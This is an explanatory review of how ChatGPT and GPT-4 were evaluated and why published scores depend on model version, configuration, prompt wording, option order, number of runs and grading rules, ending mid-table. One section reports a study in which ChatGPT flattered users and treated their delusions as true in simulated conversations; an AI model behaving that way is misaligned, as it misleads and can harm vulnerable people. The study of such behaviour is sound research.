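# Methodological weaknesses in published evaluations of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the reporting standards proposed to fix them

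## How ChatGPT and GPT-4 were tested and what a published score depends on

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that is trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next and then trained further to hold a conversation. The first ChatGPT used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed in March 2023. Both could attempt almost any question in ordinary language, so doctors, lawyers and teachers could test them with material they already had. Thousands of papers followed, and the main result in most of them was the share of exam questions, medical cases or coding problems that the model got right.

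An evaluation is a study that gives a model a set of tasks, marks the answers and reports a score. People tend to quote the score without describing the study, although small decisions about method can change the score a lot. The main remedy researchers have proposed is reporting standards, which are agreed lists of what a paper must state about how a study was done.

### A typical study of 2023

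Researchers choose questions, usually from a past exam or a commercial question bank, and drop the ones with pictures. They paste each question into the ChatGPT website or write a short program that sends it to the model. They then compare the replies with the answer key and report the percentage correct, often next to the human pass mark.

Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, tested ChatGPT on the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-part exam for American doctors. They took 376 sample questions from the exam's official website and removed those with images, which left 350 by their count, although their figures for the three parts add up to 343. They put each question to ChatGPT in three forms: without the answer options, as the original multiple choice, and as multiple choice with a request to justify the answer. They started a new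 chat for each entry so that earlier questions could not affect later replies. Two physicians independently marked each reply accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled the 21 items on which they could not agree.

On the first part of the exam, without answer options, ChatGPT scored 75.0% if indeterminate replies are excluded and 45.4% if they are included. These percentages imply that 54 of its 119 replies were correct and 47 were indeterminate. The pass mark is around 60%, so ChatGPT passed or failed by about 15 percentage points, depending on which score is used. Kung and colleagues reported both scores, and their abstract described ChatGPT as "at or near the passing threshold" on all three parts.

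Gilson, Safranek and colleagues (2023), in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, typed their questions into the website by hand and reported using the 15 December 2022 version. Other teams bypassed the website. Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, wrote a program that sent a practice US bar exam to the GPT-3.5 model text-davinci-003. They tried seven kinds of prompt and several settings, ran 107 sample exams, and had the program read the answers. Fewer than 1% of replies needed special handling. Their headline score, from the best prompt and settings, was 50.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

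### How OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams

The best-known exam results came from GPT-4's developer, OpenAI. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists results in a 34-row table, from school exams to sommelier tests. GPT-4 scored 75% on a set of medical self-assessment questions and solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems. OpenAI placed the model's simulated bar exam score around the 90th percentile of test takers, but other researchers later disputed that ranking.

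According to an appendix, OpenAI used recent public exams or practice books it had bought. For multiple-choice sections, the prompt opened with example questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and an answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question, and in most runs a program extracted the answer letter from that explanation. For most of these sections, OpenAI refined its method on one exam and ran a second exam once for the final score. This was a sensible precaution, because a method tuned on the test questions tends to look better than it is. GPT-4 also got one attempt at each essay question, and one or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the formal essays.

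The appendix also reports that a bug cut short the model's replies on two mathematics contests, which OpenAI reran after fixing it. Because of a code mismatch, the model chose the answer letter in a separate step in some runs, but OpenAI believed this had minimal effect. The column headed "GPT-4" covers three versions of the model: one from 1 March 2023 for multiple choice, an unfinished one from 23 February for free responses, and one from December 2022 for a biology olympiad. A grade for a school exam with both kinds of question therefore combines answers from two versions.

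### Six things behind a percentage

A published score depends on which version of the model was tested, and OpenAI can revise a model without changing its name. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version that a researcher can request by its exact name for as long as the provider keeps it available. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Turbo* page describes snapshots as a way to keep "performance and behavior" consistent. An *alias* is a general name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. In OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), "gpt-4-0314" is a snapshot and "gpt-4" is an alias for the latest version. The alias was due to move to a new snapshot on 27 June 2023, and OpenAI acknowledged that newer versions might do worse on some tasks. A paper that names only "gpt-4" therefore doesn't identify which snapshot was tested.

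OpenAI also retires model snapshots. According to its *Deprecations* page, gpt-4-0314 shut down on 26 March 2026, and its successor, gpt-4-0613, was scheduled to shut down on 23 October, along with the alias "gpt-4". By November 2026, neither gpt-4-0613 nor "gpt-4" was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

Two versions of a model can have similar average scores but differ widely on individual exams. OpenAI tested GPT-4 before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and its average score on the multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Its microeconomics score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, while its chemistry score rose from 58.3% to 71.7%. Some of this variation is surely chance, since the microeconomics drop amounts to four questions out of thirty.

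The **configuration** is everything set around the model in a test: hidden instructions, temperature, reasoning mode, tools and web access. *Temperature* controls how random the model's choice of words is. Higher values make the output more varied and less predictable, according to NYU's guide *Effect of Temperature*. Temperature may have little effect on the score. In Bommarito and Katz's test, where the reply was a short ranking of letters, the model averaged 49.9%, 50.2% and 49.8% at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.

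How a researcher reaches the model determines who controls its configuration. The *API* is a programming interface that lets the researcher send prompts and set options. The *chat interface* is the ChatGPT website or app, where OpenAI controls the hidden instructions, the tools and often the model. The two can change separately. When an OpenAI employee said in June 2023 that models in the API were static, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that this did not mention ChatGPT. In May 2026 OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* that it was retiring two models from ChatGPT and making no change to the API. So "we used ChatGPT" and "we used GPT-4 through the API" describe different tests, even if the underlying model was the same.

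The **prompt** is the text that the researcher sends: the question, the instructions around it, the answer options and any worked examples. Kung and colleagues changed the prompt when they removed the answer options and when they asked for a justification.

A published score depends partly on the items, which are the individual questions or tasks in the test set. Gilson and colleagues gave the same version of ChatGPT two sets of questions for the first part of the medical exam. It got 64.4% of the 87 free questions from the exam's own question writers and 44% of 100 from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank for medical students. The two results give different impressions of whether ChatGPT could pass.

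A published score can depend on the number of runs, or complete passes of the model through the items, because the model can give different answers each time. OpenAI tells its customers that model outputs are "by their nature variable". Some researchers allowed for this, including Lai, Wu and colleagues (2023), who put 191 questions to ChatGPT in three separate attempts in *Evaluating the performance of ChatGPT-4 on the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Assessment*.

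The grading rule determines how a person or program finds the model's final answer in its text and decides whether it is right. It also has to cover replies that don't commit to an answer. In Kung and colleagues' study, the treatment of those replies alone changed the score by almost thirty points.

An invented question illustrates all six. A child weighs 18 kg. The dose of a medicine is 15 mg per kg, four times a day, and the syrup contains 24 mg per ml. How many millilitres should the child get at each dose: (A) 9, (B) 11.25, (C) 13.5 or (D) 45? The answer is B. Suppose a model picks B in a first test, and the researcher then changes one thing at a time.

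| What changes | How "right" could become "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The alias now leads to a newer snapshot, which works out the amount for a whole day and picks D. |
| Configuration | The first test let the model use a calculator. This one does not, and the model slips in the division and picks C. |
| Prompt | The instructions now demand a letter with no working, and the model picks C. |
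| Items | A variant of the question gives the strength of the syrup only in a photograph of the label. The test sends text alone, and the model guesses A. |
| Number of runs | Nothing changes except that the researcher asks again, and this time the model picks A. |
| Grading rule | The model replies that the dose is 11.25 ml. A pharmacist marks this right; a program that looks for a letter finds none and marks it wrong. |

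Every row could just as well run the other way and turn a wrong answer into a right one.

### What a model can do and what it did

A model that gets a sum right on one day and wrong on another can do the sum at least some of the time. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) explains why a model's *capability* (what it can do) can differ from its *behaviour* (what it does in response to one prompt). A chatbot gets its capabilities mainly from a long and expensive first stage of training. The developer then regularly makes cheaper adjustments, which shape the chatbot's behaviour and can bring out or suppress a capability.

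Narayanan and Kapoor were responding to a widely shared paper that many readers took as proof of GPT-4's decline. The paper tested GPT-4 on whether 500 numbers were prime, all of which were, and found the June 2023 snapshot far less accurate than the March one. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "not prime", whatever the number. Neither snapshot was really working out whether a number was prime, so the lower score reflected a change in the usual answer and was no sign of lost capability.

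The gap also appears in models other than GPT-4. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that none of 300 ordinary outputs from three language models contained a certain kind of solution, although the models could reproduce it when the researchers asked for it specifically. An evaluator who looked only at the ordinary outputs might have concluded that the models could not produce it.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) separates three claims about capability that need different evidence: that a capability is absent, that it is partly present, and that it is robustly present. A clear success that luck cannot explain refutes the first claim, and a few plain failures refute the third, but neither shows how much of the capability is there. The same paper suggests writing a capability claim as *f*|*A* ≈ *g*, meaning that the model *f*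 behaves approximately like the ideal performer *g* on a stated set of inputs *A*. This notation is useful because it includes *A*, which a claim such as "GPT-4 can answer medical questions" leaves unspecified. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, which may come from several tests or make up only part of one.

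### Repeatable studies, sound conclusions and missing facts

The prime-number test was easy to repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor thanked its authors for that, and found the problem by repeating it. Reproducing a study's results does not show that its conclusion is right. Anyone who reran the 500 primes on the same two snapshots could expect much the same drop, and would be just as wrong to read it as a loss of mathematical ability. Conversely, a study of a retired snapshot may have reached a sound conclusion that nobody can now check by running it again.

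Reporting standards can correct a *fault of reporting*, which is a missing fact. The methods section of Kung and colleagues, for instance, names ChatGPT but gives no version date, which one more line would have fixed. Reporting standards can also help readers spot a *fault of design*, but disclosure doesn't correct it. OpenAI disclosed that it ran each final exam once, and the scores still rest on one run.

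Some of these faults raised the models' scores, and others lowered them. Bommarito and Katz picked their best prompt and settings on the same practice exam that supplied their headline score, which tends to raise a result. When OpenAI tested models that could not take images, it replaced each picture with a meaningless file name and treated the resulting multiple-choice scores as lower bounds. The coding test in the paper on GPT-4's supposed decline failed any answer that would not run as written. The June snapshot had started to add text around its code, so it lost marks whether or not the code was correct. The same paper's prime number test used only primes, which made the March snapshot look much better than it was and the June snapshot much worse. On an even mix of primes and non-primes, a model that always gives the same answer scores about half.

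## Which model was tested: undisclosed versions and silent updates

A score is hard to use if readers can't tell which model produced it. Some papers give only the name "ChatGPT". Others name an alias such as "gpt-4", which OpenAI later pointed at a newer snapshot. Even when a paper names the exact snapshot, OpenAI may have since withdrawn it. Recent versions of ChatGPT also route each question to a model automatically, so even the researcher may not know which one answered.

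### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

The name "ChatGPT" has covered models of very different strength. In *Performance of ChatGPT Across Different Versions in Medical Licensing Examinations Worldwide*, Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 45 studies that gave ChatGPT a national exam for doctors. They pooled the multiple-choice results and estimated accuracy at 81% for GPT-4 (95% confidence interval 78 to 84) and 58% for GPT-3.5 (53 to 63). The American pass mark is around 60%, so these scores are roughly a comfortable pass and a near miss. If a paper reports 70% for "ChatGPT" without naming the version, the result could be unusually good for GPT-3.5 or rather poor for GPT-4.

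The 23-point gap is only a rough guide to how much an unreported model version could affect a score. The exams came from 17 countries and regions, and only 14 of the studies tested both models, so some of the gap may come from differences in the exam questions.

A test date can help identify an undisclosed model. Kung and colleagues gave no version date for their ChatGPT, but their paper came out before GPT-4 did, so they must have tested an earlier model. Test dates from March 2023 onward are less informative, because the website offered GPT-3.5 to everyone and GPT-4 to paying subscribers. More than half of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed gave no exact test dates. Their review lists one study as a test of "ChatGPT Plus", which is the name of the subscription and does not identify the model the subscriber had selected.

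The dates of testing matter even when a paper specifies "GPT-4". In November 2023, OpenAI announced versions with more recent training data, moving GPT-4's cutoff from September 2021 to April 2023. Liu and colleagues point out that a study under way at the time may have put some of its questions to one version and the rest to another.

### The dispute over GPT-4's "decline"

An alias such as "gpt-3.5-turbo" is more specific than "ChatGPT", but the model behind it can change. Some researchers have chosen an alias for that reason. *ChatLog* (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to "gpt-3.5-turbo" three times a day to track how ChatGPT's answers would change as OpenAI kept updating the model. Most evaluators, however, want a score that still describes the named model when somebody reads the paper.

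*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of how much an update can matter, and many readers took it as proof that GPT-4 had declined. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. Users of the alias "gpt-4" would have been switched from the first to the second when OpenAI updated the alias that summer.

In the first version of the paper, the researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters to about 4. When asked about 17077, which is prime, the March snapshot of GPT-4 set out four steps and answered correctly, while the June snapshot answered only "No".

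*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* mainly objected that all 500 numbers were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tested composite (non-prime) numbers and found that GPT-4's usual answer had switched from "prime" in March to "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5's had switched the other way. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and mostly guessed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that much of the March snapshot's reasoning only looked like a check. For 19997, it listed the possible prime divisors from 3 to 139 and stated that none of them divided the number, without showing any of the divisions. They acknowledged that there is no sharp line between running a check and appearing to run one. A model that prints every remainder has clearly done the divisions, but one that only states each result may or may not have.

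If an update switches a model from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite", its score on a test made up only of primes falls from 100% to 0%. Its score on a balanced test of 500 primes and 500 composites stays at 50%.

Chen and colleagues then revised their paper to use a balanced set of primes and composites. On that set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June figure is close to what a model would get by always answering "composite". If the June snapshot again got 2.4% of the primes right, it needed to get 499 of the 500 composites right to reach 51.1% overall.

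The March score of 84.0% is harder to reconcile with the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor had found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime", but a model that did so would score close to 50%.

### Easy and hard composite numbers

Chen and colleagues drew their composite numbers uniformly from the range between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor used numbers in the same range that were products of two primes, and excluded any with a factor below 30 so that the model could not identify a composite from its last digit.

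That filter removes about 95% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, leaving only 906 of 16,907 with no factor below 30. Most of the others are easy to spot, since 67.4% of all composites in the range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that calls those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime and 67.4% of the composites right, or 83.7% on a balanced set. The March snapshot scored 84.0%. A model that checked whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number would have scored about 91%.

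The difference in composites probably explains most of the remaining disagreement. If the March snapshot recognised the obvious composites and called everything else prime, it would score about 84% on one side's numbers and about 50% on a balanced set with the other side's. The close match doesn't prove that the model used the last digit, because other mixtures of partial checking and guessing could produce the same total. Chen and colleagues released the models' replies along with their data, so anyone can check by sorting the March answers by each number's smallest factor.

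On this reading, both sides were partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% is very weak evidence about mathematical ability, but the two snapshots were "equally bad" only on hard composites. On ordinary numbers, with that prompt, the March snapshot could tell many composites from primes, which the June snapshot could barely do at all.

### What the instruction to think step by step did

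Chen and colleagues' own explanation was that the June snapshot had stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced the short answers but did not think this changed the main issue, because the models skipped the real checks even when they wrote out their steps.

For a second task in the revised paper, the researchers asked the models to count *happy numbers*, with and without the step-by-step instruction. A number is happy if adding up the squares of its digits, then repeating this with each result, eventually gives 1.

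| Snapshot | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 27.6% | 48.2% |

The June snapshot of GPT-4 was slightly ahead of the March one without the instruction, but 48 points behind with it. The apparent decline therefore came almost entirely from how the model responded to one line of the prompt. The June snapshot also again gave one answer to most of the questions, that there was exactly one happy number.

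This fits a change in behaviour better than a loss of mathematical capability, though it doesn't show that a different prompt would have brought the June snapshot back up to 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor granted that distinguishing behaviour from capability is little comfort to someone whose prompts have stopped working. Researchers who reuse a published prompt after an update face the same problem.

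### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The other large drop was in programming. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a practice site that marks code automatically, and asked for "the code only". The share of GPT-4's answers that were "directly executable", meaning that the site accepted them, fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this measured whether the code ran, not whether it was correct. The objection was not quite fair, because LeetCode accepts only code that passes its tests. Their complaint about the text added by the June snapshot was stronger, because that text was only formatting, probably meant to make the code display neatly on a web page.

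When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and marked the answers again, the March snapshot stayed at 52% and the June snapshot rose to 70%. The June snapshot had originally scored 42 points below the March one, but now scored 18 points above it, a lead of nine problems out of 50. The researchers still counted the formatting as a fault, because the model had not followed an instruction and its replies could break any software that passed them on unedited. That fault matters to software developers, but the 70% is a better measure of how well GPT-4 could program.

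Formatting could also distort the comparison in the other direction. In a test where GPT-4 searched Wikipedia to answer questions, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. This seems to be partly because the surrounding software expected replies in a set format, which the March snapshot often failed to use. In one example, the March snapshot had found the right answer, but the software returned an error message.

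A less dramatic result in the same paper is probably the most useful for readers of exam studies. GPT-4's score on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, a drop that would not change a clear pass but could turn a borderline pass into a fail. But 12.2% of its individual answers had changed, some no doubt by chance. A study of which topics the model gets wrong is therefore more vulnerable to an update than a study that reports only a total score.

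Neither side claimed that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse on purpose. Zaharia confirmed this to Narayanan and Kapoor, and Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### ChatGPT-5 under one unchanged name

The same problem recurred in 2025 with a newer model and a more serious subject. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, and graders counted negative behaviours, such as flattery and treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

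Part of the study repeated an earlier test through the API, using 14 of the same opening messages and the same model name, "gpt-5-chat-latest". In mid-August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative as positive behaviour, but in early October it showed more positive than negative. The researchers retested GPT-4o, an older model, in the same way and found that it had hardly changed.

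Kirgis and colleagues describe the October result as a reversal of the same order of magnitude, but that comparison relied on a language model as grader. Their human graders put positive behaviour ahead in October by 5.05 to 1.95, or about 2.6 to 1, so the change of direction is better established than its exact size. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, notes that neither this study nor the one on GPT-4's decline states how small a change it could have detected. That omission would be a problem if the study had found no change, but it casts little doubt on a swing this large.

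OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to handle distressed users better, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a deliberately difficult set of mental health conversations, the score for avoiding replies that break OpenAI's rules rose from 0.273 for the 15 August version to 0.926 for the new one. On conversations about emotional dependence, it rose from 0.507 to 0.976. OpenAI published these figures on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update.

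Kirgis and colleagues' result shows that a published safety finding about an alias can become badly out of date within two months. A paper citing the August figures in November would have misled readers by making ChatGPT look worse than it was. Their broader conclusion, that safety testing is practically useless if a product can change so much while its "version" stays the same, is too sweeping, because only the name had stayed the same. OpenAI's documentation said that "gpt-5-chat-latest" pointed to whichever snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time, so it was never presented as a fixed model.

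### Snapshots that no longer exist

Naming a snapshot avoids these problems while the snapshot is available. The dates below apply to the API and come from successive versions of OpenAI's list of retirements.

| Name in the API | What it refers to | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4 snapshot, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4 snapshot, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
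| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | GPT-4o snapshot, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | later GPT-4o snapshots | 14 January 2027 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | alias for the GPT-4o used in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | alias for the GPT-5 used in ChatGPT | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | GPT-5 snapshot, August 2025 | 11 December 2026 |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after complaints, and removed it again on 13 February 2026, when the API still offered it. A researcher in March 2026 could therefore repeat a GPT-4o study that had used the API, but not one that had used the ChatGPT website.

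In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, but the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted three years, which is long enough for most follow-up studies. GPT-5's first snapshot will have lasted sixteen months by the time it is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, and three months for specialised versions such as the chat aliases. It gave only three months' notice that the last two GPT-4o snapshots would be retired on 14 October 2026, and its list of retirements gives no reason for the shorter notice.

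These retirements already limit follow-up work on the studies in this section. Nobody can now test the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 on new prime numbers. The two aliases that Kirgis and colleagues tested are also gone, and one was retired before their paper appeared. Only what the researchers saved remains. With a full set of replies, others can mark the answers again or sort them in new ways, as with the composites above, but they can't find out how the model would have answered other questions.

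### What a snapshot name guarantees

Providers promise to keep serving the same version of a model under a given snapshot name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that users have no practical way to confirm this, and they built a cheap way to detect changes. Some APIs return, along with each word, the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely options. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) every hour for more than four months of 2025 and looked for sudden shifts in those probabilities.

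The researchers found 37 suspected changes, none of them on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI itself. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI keeps its word, and the best evidence against the suspicion that every named model is secretly changing. However, the researchers flagged only large changes, to avoid false alarms, and could monitor only endpoints that return probabilities. They did flag one change in GPT-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so the change may have been harmless, but it is a reason for papers to name the host as well as the snapshot. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a similar method that needs only the text of the replies, and reports running it on 131 endpoints.

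A seller might also secretly serve a different model from the one advertised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this *model substitution* and warns that it invalidates benchmarks run through third-party APIs. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers in the code of 187 academic papers, many of them by authors in places where OpenAI and its rivals don't sell access. They tested three of the resellers in detail, using replies to a fixed set of questions to identify the model behind each of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints failed the test. At two resellers, "GPT-5" most resembled a small open model called GLM-4, and one reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

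The method's errors are too rare to explain eleven failures. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on endpoints whose models they knew, it flagged a genuine model as a substitute 3% of the time and missed a substitute 5% of the time. Their results don't show that any of the 187 papers is wrong, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat those studies and tested only three of the services.

A substitute model may not lower the score much on some tests. On hard science questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 42.9% and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.6%, though on competition mathematics they got 3.3% and 14.4%. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, but for unknown reasons its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, against 83.8% through Google's own API. An author who tested it through a reseller and reported its name in good faith would have understated its accuracy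 by more than half.

Even a host that serves the advertised model can change its output. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that providers often adjust the default temperature, add hidden instructions or discourage repetition without saying so. The paper presents a test for detecting hosts that swap in a cheaper model for a fraction of requests. The test allows for these adjustments, and from 200 replies it usually detects a host that makes the swap for one request in ten. But it requires a copy of the genuine model for comparison, so outsiders can't use it on GPT-4, which OpenAI never released for download.

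A snapshot name is therefore good evidence of which model was tested if the researcher used the provider's own API, but much weaker evidence if they went through a reseller. It doesn't specify the temperature or other settings, guarantee the same answer twice, or show how the model behaves inside ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website with "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name that OpenAI provided for testing ChatGPT's behaviour. The API version showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour, and the website version suggested outside help about 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the differences were smaller, and the website did slightly worse than the API.

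### When ChatGPT picks the model

Since 2025, a single test of ChatGPT may involve several models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes a setting, GPT-5.1 Auto, that sends each question to the model best suited to it, so most users never choose a model. One of those models, GPT-5.1 Instant, also varies whether it reasons at length before answering. A researcher who pastes 200 exam questions into ChatGPT on this setting gets a score for the whole product, including how it routes questions. If OpenAI changes the routing, the score can change even if the models stay the same.

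Testing through the API is not a full substitute for testing the website. OpenAI has also introduced routing that moves sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that this routing operates in the API and no way to test it at scale with a program. Researchers who study the website therefore have to treat "ChatGPT" as the thing they tested, and record the date, account type, selected setting and any model name shown on screen. For some research questions, the website is the right thing to test because it is what a patient or student would have used, but the results can't support a claim about one particular model.

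OpenAI's own reports have a similar problem. In its safety report on GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI says its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from those it previously published under the same names.

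## How the wording and format of the prompt change the score

Two researchers can test the same model snapshot on the same questions and get different scores because they wrote different prompts. *Prompt sensitivity* is how much a model's answers or score change when the prompt changes but the questions don't. If it is large, a published score depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

### Changes that keep the task the same and changes that add help

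A model's score shouldn't change when a prompt is paraphrased ("Pick the best answer" for "Select the correct option"), when its layout changes (punctuation, spacing, capitals or labels), or when the answer options are reordered. A person who knew the answer would still know it after any of these changes, so if the score moves, the model is inconsistent or the marking is faulty.

Worked examples and requests to reason step by step give the model extra help. An example shows what an answer should look like and sometimes how to reach it. A request to reason gets the model to write out intermediate steps that it can then build on. In Chen and colleagues' test of happy numbers, asking for step-by-step reasoning roughly tripled the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Scores with and without such help come from different test conditions, so readers need to know which condition produced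 a reported score.

Prompting a model to reason before it answers doesn't always raise its score. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It scored 67.2% when it answered at once and 66.8% when it reasoned first.

### Layout and paraphrase

The best-known early results come mostly from small open models, which anyone can download and run. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the prompt's layout, using rules that generate equivalent versions by varying colons, spaces, line breaks, capitals and numbering. They applied these rules to 53 tasks and measured the *spread*, the score with the best layout minus the score with the worst. With only ten random layouts per task,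 the median spread was 7.5 points, and for Meta's open model Llama-2-13B, the spread reached 76 points on some tasks.

In one example, the model had to say whether a passage contained a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would get about 25%, so the model didn't score 4.3% just because it didn't know the answers; something about the colons made it choose wrong labels.

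In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied paraphrase on a much larger scale, with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite the instructions and then removed the faulty versions by hand, which left around 200 wordings per task. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered one open model's score by 28 points on average and raised the score of a larger model in the same family by 46.

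Paraphrasing the prompt also changed which model scored highest. On one task, the open model T0pp ranked first under one wording and ninth under another. Mizrahi and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every wording puts the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. Models had done especially badly on the word tasks, and each wording was tested on only 100 samples, so these rankings were probably less reliable than most.

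Both teams also tested OpenAI models, but not GPT-4. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated that running everything on GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars. In their most striking result for GPT-3.5, the model scored 4% when asked to compare the length of two words and say which was longer, and 70% when the two words were in quotation marks. When the question was which word had more letters, adding quotation marks cut its score from 55% to 24%.

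The researchers picked these pairs as extreme cases, and the 4% looks suspicious because a model that named one of the two words at random would be right about half the time. Either GPT-3.5 was misreading the question or the marking script was rejecting many of its replies. In a less selective comparison, the benchmark's original wording scored higher than the estimated average over all paraphrases in 29 of 40 combinations of model and task. Most published scores depend on that single wording, so they may be slightly too high.

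Sclar and colleagues searched 320 prompt layouts per task for GPT-3.5 and found a median spread of 6.4 points between the best and worst layouts. The spread was at least 14.8 points for a quarter of the tasks. Their program accepted a reply only if it began with the expected answer, so a reply that opened with "The answer is" was presumably marked wrong. Because the spread compares the extremes of a long search, two researchers who each choose one sensible layout will usually get much closer scores.

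### The order of the answer options

Most exam studies use multiple-choice questions, so a model's bias toward certain letters could change its scores considerably. Zheng and colleagues tested for this bias by moving the right answer to the same position in every question. GPT-3.5 scored 65.3% when the answer was always A, 68.5% for B, 74.2% for C and 60.9% for D. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the four letters, it chose C 32.3% of the time and D 19.6%. The bias seems to come mainly from the letters, because it almost disappeared when the researchers removed them and had the model write out its chosen option.

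The 13-point range hardly affects the score on an ordinary exam. The four scores average 67.2%, the same as GPT-3.5's score with the options in their original order. Even if C were the correct answer to 40% of the questions and each other letter to 20%, the score would be about 68.6% based on these figures. The bias would matter more in a short test whose answer key favors one letter, or in a study of which questions a model gets wrong.

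*Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports the largest published effect of option order on GPT-4's score. On a set of abstract algebra questions, GPT-4 scored 57% with the options in their usual order, but its score could fall to 27% or rise to 80% with other orders. The researchers got these extremes by using the correct answers to choose the worst or best order for each question separately, which no exam would do. Under the same procedure, the score of a model that always picked C could range from 0% to 100%.

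The gap is better read as the share of questions on which GPT-4 was right or wrong depending on the order of the answer options. This share was 53% in algebra, where GPT-4 was often unsure, and 13% on a logic test where it scored 92.3%. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) likewise reports that reordering affected GPT-3.5 more than GPT-4.

| What the researchers varied | Open model | OpenAI models |
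|---|---|---|
| Layout, 320 versions (Sclar and colleagues) | Llama-2-70B: median spread 17.1 points, largest 87.6 | GPT-3.5: median spread 6.4 points, largest 56.2 |
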